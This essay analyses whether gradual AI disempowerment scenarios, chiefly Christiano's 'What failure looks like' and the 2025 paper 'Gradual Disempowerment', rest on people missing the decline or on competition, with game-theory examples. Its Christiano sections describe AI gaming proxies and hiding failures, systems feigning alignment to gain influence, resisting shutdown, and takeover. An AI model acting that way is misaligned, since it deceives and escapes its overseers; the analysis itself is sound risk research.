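# Whether gradual AI disempowerment scenarios assume that people miss the decline or see it and cannot stop competing

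## What is the difference between missing a decline and being unable to stop it?

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence takes over work and decisions that people used to supply. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea in contrast to the better-known scenario in which an AI system seizes power abruptly. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them, and that this dependence shrinks as machines replace human labour and thought. The process requires no attack or rebellion, and people might live comfortably throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways civilisation could fail, allows for a future in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real say in civilisation's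 direction. BlueDot Impact, which runs a course on the subject, imagines a visitor to the year 2040 who finds abundant money, charming AI companions and perhaps even elections, but also governments that can no longer change the system they nominally run.

People might let AI gradually disempower them for two different reasons. In an unnoticed decline, they do not stop the loss of power because they do not see it or do not understand what they see. In visible competition, they understand the loss but keep competing because anyone who holds back alone falls behind rivals.

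*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) is a fairly clear example of a scenario in which people miss the decline. It describes a "slow invisible erosion" of people's part in the economy, which continues while governments rush from one visible emergency to the next, and societies that lose the ability to perceive that their values are eroding. By contrast, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a decline that people see but cannot stop in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He expects voters to fear for their jobs and every politician to promise protection. He expects voters to grow frustrated as these promises fail, election after election, because politicians have no workable way to slow automation and competitive pressure constrains whichever party wins.

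The two problems have different remedies. If people are missing the decline, measuring and publishing how much influence they still have could end it. If competition keeps rivals from stopping it, publishing the same figures would make the decline clearer but wouldn't remove the pressure to compete.

The geographer Jared Diamond drew an older version of this distinction in his lecture *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2003) and his book *Collapse* (2005). He lists four ways a society can fail: it may not anticipate a problem, not perceive it once it has arrived, not try to solve it, or try and not succeed. Unnoticed decline mostly fits the second, which includes "creeping normalcy", a worsening so slow that people's idea of what is normal declines with it. Visible competition fits the third, as does an overused fishery where each boat reasons that any fish it spares will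 go to somebody else. Efforts that are too small and start too late fit the fourth. The match is imperfect because the third category also includes elites who profit from the damage and psychological denial, in which people suppress a perception because it is too painful. Someone in denial already has the facts and has no rival to fear, so neither better statistics nor a treaty would obviously help.

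### What counts as noticing

"People notice" can describe several states of mind, and a scenario may grant one of them while ruling out the next.

The weakest form of awareness is a vague sense that something is wrong. People may feel that elections change less than they used to, or that officials can no longer explain their decisions, without connecting either to AI. They might well blame one party and vote for another. Even this vague sense may be missing. A reader commenting on *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, a post on the forum LessWrong about how threats weaken those who have to respond to them, pointed out that losing influence can feel like gaining it. Someone who types a short instruction and gets back a video or a research report enjoys a feeling of power, even though they contribute a shrinking share of what gets made.

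Diagnosing a decline correctly takes more than seeing it. People must also understand what they are losing, what is causing the loss, and where it leads if nobody acts. Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy on the eve of the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections, mostly knew the entrepreneurs and "can see what's happening", yet missed out on most of the new wealth. His remark leaves open whether they only saw the mills going up or also understood that mills would make land much less important. The example illustrates misunderstanding in the first case and an inability to respond in the second.

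Common knowledge is what everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else does. When one student says it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) borrows another example from the psychologist Steven Pinker. In Hans Christian Andersen's tale, the whole town could see that the emperor was naked, but this became common knowledge only when a child said so.

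Announcing a fact that everyone already knows can change what people do. A puzzle in the encyclopedia entry shows how. Two diners both have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see only the other's face, so each already knows that somebody at the table is messy. The cook announces that at least one diner has sauce on their face, and that a bell will ring repeatedly until the messy ones have wiped it off. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons, "If my face were clean, the other diner would have seen no sauce, realized that the announcement was about them, and wiped their face at the first ring. They didn't, so my face must be messy too." Both wipe their faces at the second ring. Neither could have worked this out without the announcement.

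Likewise, a country in which every citizen privately believes that elected officials no longer decide anything might behave just like one in which nobody believes it. *Common knowledge revisited*, a mathematical treatment, describes common knowledge as a prerequisite for agreement and coordinated action, but impossible to achieve in practice. It resolves this paradox by either describing the world more coarsely or requiring less perfect coordination. In politics, the coarser version is presumably something like a televised hearing, or an official statistic that everyone knows is on every front page.

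### What counts as stopping

The simplest way to stop is to act alone. For example, a firm might keep its staff, or a ministry might refuse to let software decide asylum claims. This works when whoever holds back loses no more by it than they gain.

When acting alone would mean losing too much, people have to act together, and understanding the situation is not enough to make that happen. The philosopher David Hume described two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help to bring in a full harvest, and both know it. The farmer with the later crop reasons that once her neighbour's corn is in, he will have nothing left to gain by returning the favour. So she does not help him, he does not help her, and a good part of both crops rots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the farmers fail because each can predict the other so well.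 Both understand their situation, but they have no way to make whoever is helped first return the help.

Joint action must also come before lock-in, the point after which a change can no longer be reversed, even by people who see it and agree to act. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, distinguishes lock-in from path dependence, in which an earlier choice makes the alternatives more expensive but does not make them unavailable. Suppose a government has dismissed its tax inspectors and uses AI to collect taxes. If it can train new inspectors over ten expensive years, that is path dependence. If no living person understands the system, and the state could not pay its bills for a month without it, the government is locked in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes the same condition in its definition of permanent disempowerment, which requires both a loss of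 influence and the permanent absence of realistic means to restore it. Heavy delegation alone does not qualify, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules or the person in charge.

*Disempowerment spirals* divides the capacity to respond in much the same way, into reasoning (noticing the problem and working out what to do), coordination, and implementation. Its main addition is that a threat can weaken all three. For example, a criminal organisation that takes over a city intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, and each success makes the next one easier. On this account, the point of no return typically comes well before the victim is at its weakest, and usually nobody can say when it passed. A commenter concludes that an organisation can only find out whether it is still able to do something by trying. A public could therefore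 notice the decline, diagnose it, and agree on a remedy before learning that the remedy no longer works.

Lock-in can also affect whether people notice a decline. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses the word for the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, in a model where humans and AI systems update their opinions partly on one another's. The outcome depends on (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N is the number of agents and the two lambdas measure how far humans trust the AI and the AI trusts humans. In simulations, the group's belief converged on the truth when this quantity was 0.9 and on a falsehood in every run when it was 1.1. The threshold is 1, so in a group of 101 the product of the two trust values only has to exceed 0.01, as it would if each were slightly above 0.1. This is a stylised model, and real people can check beliefs against evidence that no AI has influenced. Still, it describes a possibility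 that the two readings tend to hide, in which people can no longer reverse their own mistake.

### Two firms and three sets of numbers

A small example shows why full information may change nothing. Two competing firms each choose whether to keep people in charge or hand over to AI. Each gets 3 if both keep people in charge, and 2 if both hand over. If only one hands over, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1. The numbers can stand for profit or anything else the owners care about, including how much control they keep over the company.

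If its rival keeps people, a firm gets 4 by handing over to AI and 3 by keeping people too. If its rival hands over, the firm gets 2 by handing over and 1 by keeping people. Each firm does better by handing over whatever the other does, so both hand over and get 2 each, although both could have had 3 by keeping people.

This is a prisoner's dilemma: each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting alone, R (reward) for both cooperating, P (punishment) for both defecting, and S (sucker) for cooperating alone. Here the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1. According to the entry, the argument requires only that each player knows its own payoffs. Telling the firms more about each other, or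 showing them a chart of where they are both heading, does not change how the payoffs compare.

A penalty does change the comparisons. If a law fines any firm that hands over, the lone defector gets 4 minus the fine and must beat 3, while a firm that defects alongside its rival gets 2 minus the fine and must beat 1. Any fine above 1 therefore makes keeping people the better choice in both cases, and since nobody then defects, nobody pays. Should inspectors catch only some violations, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 1, so a fine of 4 works if inspectors catch more than a quarter of them. (The firms here choose only once. Firms that face the same choice every year can also reward and punish each other, and sometimes that keeps both in line without a law.)

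With different numbers, the firms hand over to AI only because they are mistaken. Keeping people is worth 3 to each firm whatever its rival does. Handing over is really worth 2 whatever the rival does, but it looks like 4, perhaps because the savings show up this quarter and the loss of control shows up in five years. Both firms compare 4 with 3 and hand over. A firm that knew the true value would compare 2 with 3 and keep its people, without needing a promise from anyone.

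That result may not hold if the payoff from keeping people depends on the rival. Suppose handing over still pays 2 and still looks like 4, but a firm that keeps people gets 3 if its rival does too and 1 if it is alone. The true situation is then what game theorists call a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but not separately. A firm that has learned the truth has to guess whether its rival will keep people. If it puts the chance of that at q, keeping people is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, which beats 2 only when q is above one half. A rival that still believes handing over pays 4 will certainly hand over. So both firms may privately learn the truth and still hand over, because each doubts that the other has learned it. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) makes the same point about the hunters, each of whom needs to know that the others are willing to come and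 also that each of the others knows this about the rest.

| What a firm gets | Keeps people, rival does too | Keeps people alone | Hands over alone | Hands over, rival does too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Plain mistake | 3 | 3 | 2 (looks like 4) | 2 (looks like 4) |
| Mistake in a stag hunt | 3 | 1 | 2 (looks like 4) | 2 (looks like 4) |

### Two tests

Two tests distinguish these cases. The information test is whether the decline would stop if everyone learned the truth and nothing else changed. The agreement test is whether it would stop if an enforceable agreement became possible and nobody learned anything new. The later sections apply both tests to each text, starting with Paul Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like".

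"The truth" includes the truth about what other people know, so passing the information test may require a public announcement rather than a private letter to each firm. Enforcement also provides information, since inspectors have to find out who is cheating. This counts as part of the agreement because the inspectors tell a firm what its rival is doing, not whether handing over is a good idea.

Four results are possible.

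If firms are simply mistaken about the payoffs, accurate information is enough to solve the problem. Being able to agree on a ban would not help, because firms that expect a payoff of 4 from handing over to AI have no reason to sign one that leaves them with 3.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the firms need only a way to hold each other to an agreement, because they already know that they would both prefer getting 3 to getting 2.

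Sometimes firms will stop handing over only if they know the truth and can also bind each other. Suppose the true payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma stay the same, but each firm believes it will get 4 when both hand over, when it will actually get 2. The firms would reject an enforceable ban because they would expect to get only 3 under it. If they learned the truth but had no ban, they would still hand over, because they would be back in the original dilemma. This may be the most realistic of the four cases, if only because governments rarely negotiate demanding treaties about problems they do not believe in.

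Sometimes the decline continues even though people know about it and can agree to act. One reason is lock-in, where people see the loss and agree to reverse it but can no longer do so. The answer therefore depends on the date, since information that would have stopped a decline in one decade may come too late in the next. The other reason is that people approve of the change. They know what they are giving up and could agree to keep it, but they prefer the comfort or the better decisions. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on values, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concedes that any assessment of lost influence rests on judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

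The results can overlap in one case, when both firms in the stag hunt have privately learned the truth and only doubt each other. Either a public announcement or a contract could then reassure them. A text that describes people who all see the problem but are waiting for someone else to act may be describing this situation, which is much easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma.

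## What do people notice in "What failure looks like"?

Paul Christiano, then an AI alignment researcher at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like* in March 2019 to replace the stock picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise. The post describes a world that has not solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what people want. AI in this world improves slowly enough that society uses it widely before the failure. In Part I, AI pursues measurable goals at the expense of the real ones, and people slowly lose control over the future. In Part II, some AI systems seek influence for themselves, and human control can collapse suddenly. People understand the danger much better in Part II than in Part I.

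### How a proxy comes apart from what people want

Christiano begins with the example of persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. Someone who wants to do this can try many messages and keep whichever works. It is harder to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to check whether the help was good. Machine learning mostly consists of trying things and doing more of what works, so it widens the gap between how well people can do the two tasks. People therefore give AI a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. As the AI gets better at raising the score, the score becomes a less reliable measure of what they want.

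In the law enforcement example, the proxies are the number of complaints and people's reported sense of security. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a month and victims report half of them, which makes 500 complaints. An AI system can reduce that to 450 by preventing 100 burglaries, or by making the process unpleasant enough that only 45% of victims report. The count is the same either way, so a system that is trying to lower it will pick whichever method is easier. If burglaries rise to 1,200 but victims report only a quarter of them, complaints fall by 40%, to 300, even though there are 20% more burglaries. Christiano expects automated policing to end up hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens.

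Police forces have done some of this without AI. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, discusses CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and that informs officers' pay and promotion. One year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that actual crime was down only about 40%. If the officers were right, a crime had become about a third as likely as before to be recorded. Crime had still fallen, and Clarke grants that CompStat initially made cities much safer. One reason people keep a corrupted proxy is that it can still be useful.

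In the legislation example, an AI system scores well when laws seem to address real problems, so it can either address those problems or change what voters see. Christiano expects the second eventually, through "undermining our ability to actually perceive problems" and through increasingly convincing stories about where the world is going. People given a false crime figure can still count the burglaries on their own street, but they may never think to do so if AI also shapes what they read and which problems seem important to them.

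The process therefore causes the failure to notice, because it gives even attentive people a false picture of what is happening. In the comments on his post, Christiano lists "people being asleep at the wheel", along with war and very fast AI progress, among the things that would make matters worse but that his story does not need.

### Who sees what, and when

At first, people notice when a proxy has gone wrong, improve it, and restrict the worst abuses. Donald Hobson, a commenter, imagines an AI that reduces reported crime by making the report forms longer. People would quickly notice, and they would have to correct the AI many times before it found a trick they couldn't spot. Hobson finds this reassuring because he thinks such undetectable tricks are rare and a series of public failures would make people slower to deploy AI. But each correction removes a trick that people can detect and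 leaves the ones they can't, so we would expect a long record of successful repairs in Christiano's story too.

Christiano gave a more detailed version in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He compares an AI system to an employee who cares only about performance reviews. If the employee is reviewed weekly, it fakes a good week. Its supervisor finds out the next week and starts penalising anything that looks bad within a month, so the faking stops. Lengthening the review period fixes every problem observed so far and leaves only deceptions that take longer to discover than any before. Filan asked why people would do something "so transparently silly". Christiano replied that it might not look silly. If a system has never misbehaved and its supervisors expect to discover any misconduct within five years, he said, it is a hard empirical question whether the system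 could do something worse, and the question may still be hard when it kills them.

In the 2019 post, the repairs eventually become too difficult for human reasoning, so people use trial and error for them as well. The system that makes the repairs pursues some measurable goal of its own.

By then many members of the public have "a vague sense that something has gone wrong". They may push hard for reform, but Christiano expects most of these efforts to be poorly directed.

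In the scenario, intellectual elites know more but are unsure whether things are going badly. People do get richer for a while, and the forces taking control away from humans look much like corporate lobbying or self-serving officials. People can reasonably ask whether an AI's purposes are any worse than those of a company's shareholders. Clarke adds that anyone who thinks the world is fine can cite rising figures, because the AI is optimising them, while anyone who disagrees may have only a feeling that life could be better.

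Well-informed commenters on the post had a similar disagreement about their own time. Zvi thought Part I described current events and asked what one should do if the collapse had already begun. Tobias Baumann thought it described perennial problems that advanced AI might make better or worse.

Christiano writes that some states "may really put on the brakes", but that they will "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". This is the only place in Part I where anyone seriously resists and loses to a rival. He adds that the system is optimising for the appearance of prosperity, among other things, so some of the other states' lead may be an illusion, though presumably not the military part.

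Christiano also warns that there may be no single moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. Many could be privately uneasy but lack the common knowledge they would need to act together.

### How much a person would have to understand

Carl Shulman complained in the comments that the post misleads readers into imagining a takeover without robot armies. The news site Vox had just described Part I as human irrelevance rather than extinction. Christiano agreed that robot armies matter in Part II, but he expects developers in Part I to avoid such crude failures. They could, for example, train AI to take actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. The videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong. To see the deeper problem, people would have to engage with complicated facts "that are beyond human comprehension", and checking whether robots are killing anyone would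 not reveal it.

Shulman pointed out that Christiano had described AI systems tampering with the cameras. Christiano thought people would probably prevent that for a long time, because most ways of corrupting a sensor involve earlier steps that a weaker AI could recognise as suspicious. On this view, people can have accurate footage and still not understand what it shows.

Wei Dai suggested a worse possibility, "AI-powered memetic warfare" that leaves all humans effectively insane. Christiano classified this as a different problem from intent alignment. Dai replied that it looked like an extreme case of getting what you measure. That seems right as far as noticing is concerned, since propaganda and over-optimised legislation both damage people's ability to see what is happening. But the two may need different remedies. Governments that attack each other's citizens with propaganda could in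 principle agree to stop, but that remedy isn't available when a government's own AI misleads its voters as a by-product of pursuing good ratings, because there is no opposing side to negotiate with.

Another of Dai's scenarios involves much more competition. Some countries try to stop AI-managed companies from merging, for ideological or safety reasons, while others let one AI run their whole economy to gain an advantage, and that AI eventually turns on everybody. Christiano called this a risk factor that compounds the dangers he describes without changing their broad outline, so in 2019 he did not regard a race between countries as essential to his story.

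Shulman also doubted that Part I could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation. If they had already lost the power to undo it, they would soon lose nearly everything else. Another commenter, SoerenMind, replied that using AI to build better-aligned AI works only if people can check the AI's solutions, in which case supervising it would have been relatively easy anyway.

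Christiano partly conceded the point about time. He expected a robot takeover to follow fairly soon, perhaps within a year, and called Part I misleading in that sense. He wrote that if AI has enclosed the sun in solar collectors by 2050, it isn't clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048. He focused on the earlier period because he thought it was the last chance to change the outcome.

### Would the truth, or a treaty, stop Part I?

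Part I passes the information test in its early stages, because people fix the problems they recognise. The test is harder to apply later, when nobody could follow the whole truth. If everyone instead received a short summary they could trust, such as "the crime figures are false, and your vote no longer affects policy", a state that had kept up with its rivals only to share in their prosperity could stop competing, because it would know the prosperity was illusory. But a state that feared invasion would still have a reason to keep the AI that ran its army, even after learning that it was losing control of its institutions.

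An agreement to stop competing would help less in Part I. Without new information, a vaguely uneasy public and elites who dispute whether anything is wrong would not know what to prohibit. Inspectors would also need to measure compliance, and whatever they measured would be another proxy for AI to satisfy on paper.

Part I therefore mainly describes a decline that people don't notice. To stop it, they would first need to understand it, and later they would probably also need an agreement with their rivals. The main weakness of this reading is that it treats the sentence about states that slow down as secondary. A reader who thinks that sentence describes the real obstacle will see far more competition in the story.

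Clarke asks why nobody would stop the trend described in "What failure looks like" in time and gives five reasons: short-term incentives, lobbying by those who profit, genuine ambiguity about whether the change is bad, dependence on AI, and opposition from the AI systems themselves. According to Clarke, the first three apply even though the long-term harm is apparent "at least to some people". For example, a police chief may realise that minimising reported crime has perverse results, but fixing this would probably raise the department's reported crime rate and damage the chief's career. In a later summary of the post, Clarke writes that competitive pressures keep the systems in use "despite some people pointing out this is a bad idea".

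This makes competition more prominent than it is in the original. But noticing is still a problem in Clarke's account, because the decline is apparent to only some people. Clarke argues that disagreement about how serious a problem is makes collective action harder, so the ambiguity helps keep the competition going.

Clarke's first three reasons explain a delay, and the other two explain why it might become permanent. To illustrate dependence, Clarke imagines research showing that electricity will make the future worse. Some people would look for ways to modify the grid, and others would try to discredit the research, but hardly anyone would give up electricity. AI could be even harder to give up, because a society whose doctors and lawyers are machines would probably close most of its medical and law schools.

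The colonisation of New Zealand is Clarke's closest precedent. Trade with the British made the Māori better off at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi knowing that it would bring more settlers. Tribes without guns were devastated in the Musket Wars, so each tribe also had a pressing reason to sell land for guns. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. Real ambiguity, rivalry between tribes and finally force all contributed, and the chiefs' understanding of the danger probably mattered less with each decade. Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive and leaves it to future work to look for cases where the same pressures did not lock anything in.

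Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that dependence and AI opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in, and that the other three were less important. Christiano seems to agree about opposition, since a commenter quotes him as later saying that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in". If so, the failure in Part I becomes irreversible largely by turning into the failure in Part II.

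### Part II: a danger people know about

In Part II, developers train AI systems by searching through a vast number of possible ways for a system to behave and keeping those that score well. In the comments, Christiano gives the example of a system that wants paperclips in the very long run. It scores well because it reasons that this will help it get paperclips later, so training preserves it. From outside, it looks the same as a system that just wants to do its job. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem honest does not solve this, because seeming honest then becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would by default.

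In Part II, people see some of the danger. From time to time an automated company runs off with the money, or a law enforcement system seizes resources to avoid being shut down after its misconduct comes to light. The post predicts "a general understanding of this dynamic", which is much more than the vague unease of Part I. But people lack a good estimate of how large the risk is, and reducing it may be expensive. Christiano thinks they may not respond until they get a clear warning shot, a failure bad enough to alarm everyone but small enough to survive. If they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never have a medium-sized one to warn them.

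Clarke suggests that if AI develops too fast, the first warning may already be the catastrophe, while if it develops too slowly, people may ignore the warnings or never get any. A commenter called niplav is a little more hopeful, because AI systems that plan to betray people have a reason to strike before their rivals do, and a premature attempt would give people a chance to respond. Richard Ngo argued that the most influential systems would police one another because they would have the most to lose from a catastrophe. Dai answered with the counterexample of China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power without a strong way to coordinate.

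Ngo later lost some confidence in Part II because the post does not say which shocks people could recover from. It leaves unclear whether AI would have to control the military to prevent recovery, or whether controlling basic infrastructure would be enough. This is a serious gap for anyone relying on monitoring, since officials need to know what threshold to watch for.

Once society can no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, the influence-seeking systems have less reason to behave well. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, their failures make the shock worse, and more systems fail in turn. Everyone would notice this, but too late to correct it.

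The post therefore describes both a gradual decline and a sudden loss of control. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed this out when Kulveit and colleagues announced *Gradual Disempowerment*, objecting to a line that credited Christiano with arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. In Greenblatt's reading, Christiano was mostly arguing against a sudden jump in what AI can do, and people could still suddenly lose control to systems they had long known to be powerful.

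### What knowing the size of the risk would change

People in Part II know about the danger but not its size, and a small example shows why that matters. Suppose ten countries would each gain 5 by handing some vital function to AI, and each would lose 200 in a collapse. Suppose also that every handover raises the chance of a collapse by the same amount.

If each handover adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, all ten together give each country an expected loss of 2. That is less than the 5 it gains, so no country wants a ban. If each handover adds 1 point, the expected loss is 20, and every country would be better off with a ban. Without one, they all go ahead, because a country that holds back alone gives up 5 and reduces its own expected loss by only 2. If each handover adds 3 points, a country's own handover raises its expected loss by 6, which is more than it gains, so it holds back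 whatever the others do.

So the truth might make a treaty pointless, essential or unnecessary. In this example, countries need a treaty when each handover adds between 0.25 and 2.5 points. The upper figure is ten times the lower one because there are ten countries, and with a hundred countries it would be a hundred times as large.

Part II could also pass the information test if "the truth" included which AI systems were secretly seeking influence. Owners would then have a selfish reason to shut those systems down, because they could otherwise lose their money to them. Knowing that some systems are dangerous, but not which ones, is much less useful because the only safe response is to hold back all of them.

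People in Part II start in a better position on the agreement test than people in Part I, because they know roughly what they fear. A way to enforce limits on automation would help if the countries already believed the risk was large enough.

Part II is thus closer to a scenario in which people see the decline and cannot stop competing, but it matches only loosely. The 2019 post explains people's waiting only by uncertainty and expense, which might also make a single world government with no rivals hesitate.

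### When changes can no longer be rolled back

Christiano added competition to his explanation two years later, when Filan asked why it would be hard to take work back from AI. He said there may be no comparably efficient alternative, which makes opting out a "very hard coordination problem", and that people may be unsure whether things are going well or badly. The first reason is close to visible competition and the second to unnoticed decline, and he did not choose between them.

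He also described how not knowing what would fix the problem can keep developers competing. He imagined many people who are "vaguely concerned" about a correlated failure of AI systems but have no clear remedy to demand. If they can say only that everyone should be scared and perhaps do less, each developer will answer that somebody else would "do it even worse". A developer might accept a specific rule that also bound its competitors, but nobody can write that rule until they know what would work.

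At some point, people can no longer stop the decline even if they know about it and agree to act. Christiano imagines 10 billion humans who have delegated most work to 100 billion AI systems of human ability. If people discover that this has gone badly, the AI systems may already control the means by which people would have replaced them, unlike employees caught embezzling a little money. In the performance-review version, AI systems trying to get perfect reviews forever can either keep people from ever finding out or let them find out after they have lost control of the reviews.

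"What failure looks like" (2019) already contains the second of these endings, in a version of Part II without any overt catastrophe. As armies and bureaucracies become more automated, human authority comes to depend on a complicated system. One day military leaders find that an order they gave is ignored. They panic and respond strongly, but their response relies on the same system and may fail in the same way.

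In the interview, Christiano thought a quieter ending was more likely. He compared humanity to someone who is very rich on paper and gives instructions, but nothing ever seems to happen, and they can't find out why or whom to hold accountable. He expected this because he didn't think people would push back very hard in the cases where they fail. If they were really unhappy with what the machines were doing, he expected something more like violent conflict. On this view, the decline stays gradual partly because people don't understand it well enough to fight.

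People might not have long to learn. Christiano's best guess was that AI would make human labour obsolete one to five years after it doubled human productivity. A public inquiry followed by a treaty negotiation could easily take longer.

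## What does the 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" assume?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI system does what its operator asks, whereas in Christiano's story AI systems pursue the wrong goals. They also call an economy, a state or a culture "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. They consider today's societies fairly well aligned by this standard.

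### Why societies serve people

People steer an economy or a state partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because it can't run without them. The paper uses a cup of coffee as an example. The farmers, transport workers and baristas who supply it mostly work for their own benefit, and customers can pay them because most customers also earn money by doing useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century.

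A government likewise needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. It therefore has a reason to educate them even if its leaders care only about power, and it has to worry that soldiers might refuse an order. Culture has a cruder safeguard, which is that a harmful ideology can spread widely but eventually loses its followers if it ruins their communities.

Earlier machines replaced people only at narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do, and AI could take over that job too. Most people would then lose their wages and, without a great deal of redistribution, their spending power. Strikes would lose their force because employers could replace strikers with AI. Governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies, and an ideology could spread among machines even if it treated people badly. AI would also be better than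 people at doing the harmful things that institutions already reward.

Some governments already depend less on their citizens because they live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. According to research cited in "Gradual Disempowerment", such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, while citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. Norway fits a simple version of this theory poorly, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but most Norwegians also work and pay tax.

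In the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), a later post by Kulveit, a reader asked why modern economies already support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Another replied that people who do contribute care about relatives who don't. That explains why many pensioners live comfortably, but it would protect no one if the relatives had lost their power too. A third reader cited *The Dictator's Handbook*, a book about how rulers keep power. According to the book, a ruler who needs skilled workers will pay for schools and roads, but one whose country has gold near its ports needs neither.

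The objection still has some force, because laws, habits and affection might protect people long after they stop being useful. The paper's argument depends on these protections eventually failing, and no society has yet tested whether they would.

### How the safeguards weaken one another

If the economy stops serving people, they could ask the state to tax AI companies, and if the state stops serving them, they could turn to public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues don't expect these checks to work, because influence can pass from one system to another whether or not it helps people. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from AI could do the same, and most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI.

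If AI takes most jobs, the government could tax AI companies and send everyone a generous payment. This would make up for lost wages, but the government would no longer need to keep its citizens productive and cooperative, because it would no longer rely on their taxes. In the paper's terms, society would have shifted the burden of keeping the economy aligned onto the state, while the state was also becoming less dependent on people.

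A hypothetical example shows how automation shifts leverage from citizens to their government. Suppose a government raises 100 a year, 80 of it from taxes on wages. If workers who pay a quarter of those taxes refuse to pay, the government loses 20, so it has to take them seriously. After automation, it raises 300 from AI companies and gives 150 of that to its citizens. They may be richer than before, but they have no taxes to withhold, and the government saves money whenever it stops paying one of them.

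David Duvenaud described what this might do to politics in his interview with Wiblin. If the total available for payments is fixed, he said, citizens are like baby birds cheeping for food, because whatever one gets is lost to the others. Each group then has a reason to argue that other people's way of life deserves less support, and the government has to decide who is right. He conceded that citizens could also press together for a larger total. He also expects governments to restrict protest. If 30% or 40% of the population had no job and could block roads all day, a state that allowed protest as freely as today might collapse. The state would also no longer need them to move about freely for work.

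Other remedies have the same problem. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they can say and read. Giving voters more direct control over the state makes it easier for a culture shaped by AI to influence policy through them.

A government would not necessarily abuse its new leverage. A country might guarantee the payments in its constitution, or give citizens shares in the AI companies so that their income doesn't depend on annual budgets. But the burden-shifting argument implies that these protections would be only as secure as the courts and officials who uphold them, and AI may be replacing those people too.

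### "Wouldn't humans notice what's happening?"

"Gradual Disempowerment" addresses an objection in its executive summary: "wouldn't humans notice what's happening and coordinate to stop it?" Its answer is "Not necessarily." Because the question covers both noticing and coordinating, that answer alone could mean that people miss the decline or that they see it and cannot stop competing.

The explanation that follows is almost entirely about resistance. People might try to use the state and public attitudes to preserve their economic power, but companies that gain from replacing them will use their growing wealth to influence both. These people have noticed enough to fight back, and they lose because the companies keep getting stronger.

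The summary in "Gradual Disempowerment" mentions perception only briefly. In it, companies influence public opinion as well as policy, and AI may give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which might make it harder for people to coordinate. The summary doesn't specify whether this influence would deceive people, change what they want, or only keep them from organising, and other passages support each possibility.

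### What might hide the decline

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. They describe growth and apparent prosperity in the relative version as "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power".

For example, suppose people receive 80 of an economy's total income of 100, and the economy then grows to 1,000 while their income grows to 160. Surveys of living standards would show a large improvement because people's income has doubled, but their share of the total has fallen from 80% to 16%. Anyone could calculate that share, but most people have little reason to while their own income is rising.

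Government might look better too, with less crime and corruption and more efficient services. Elections would continue, and politicians would still formally make decisions. But they might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Officials who tried to review the AI's decisions might need more AI to understand them.

More fundamentally, people may not know what has been protecting them. "Gradual Disempowerment" says the importance of society's reliance on people "can be hard to recognize because we have never seen its absence". A citizen might think she owes her rights to the constitution, without realising that they also depend heavily on the government's need for her taxes. In the first section's terms, she could notice the change by following the news about automation but fail to diagnose it as a threat to her right to vote.

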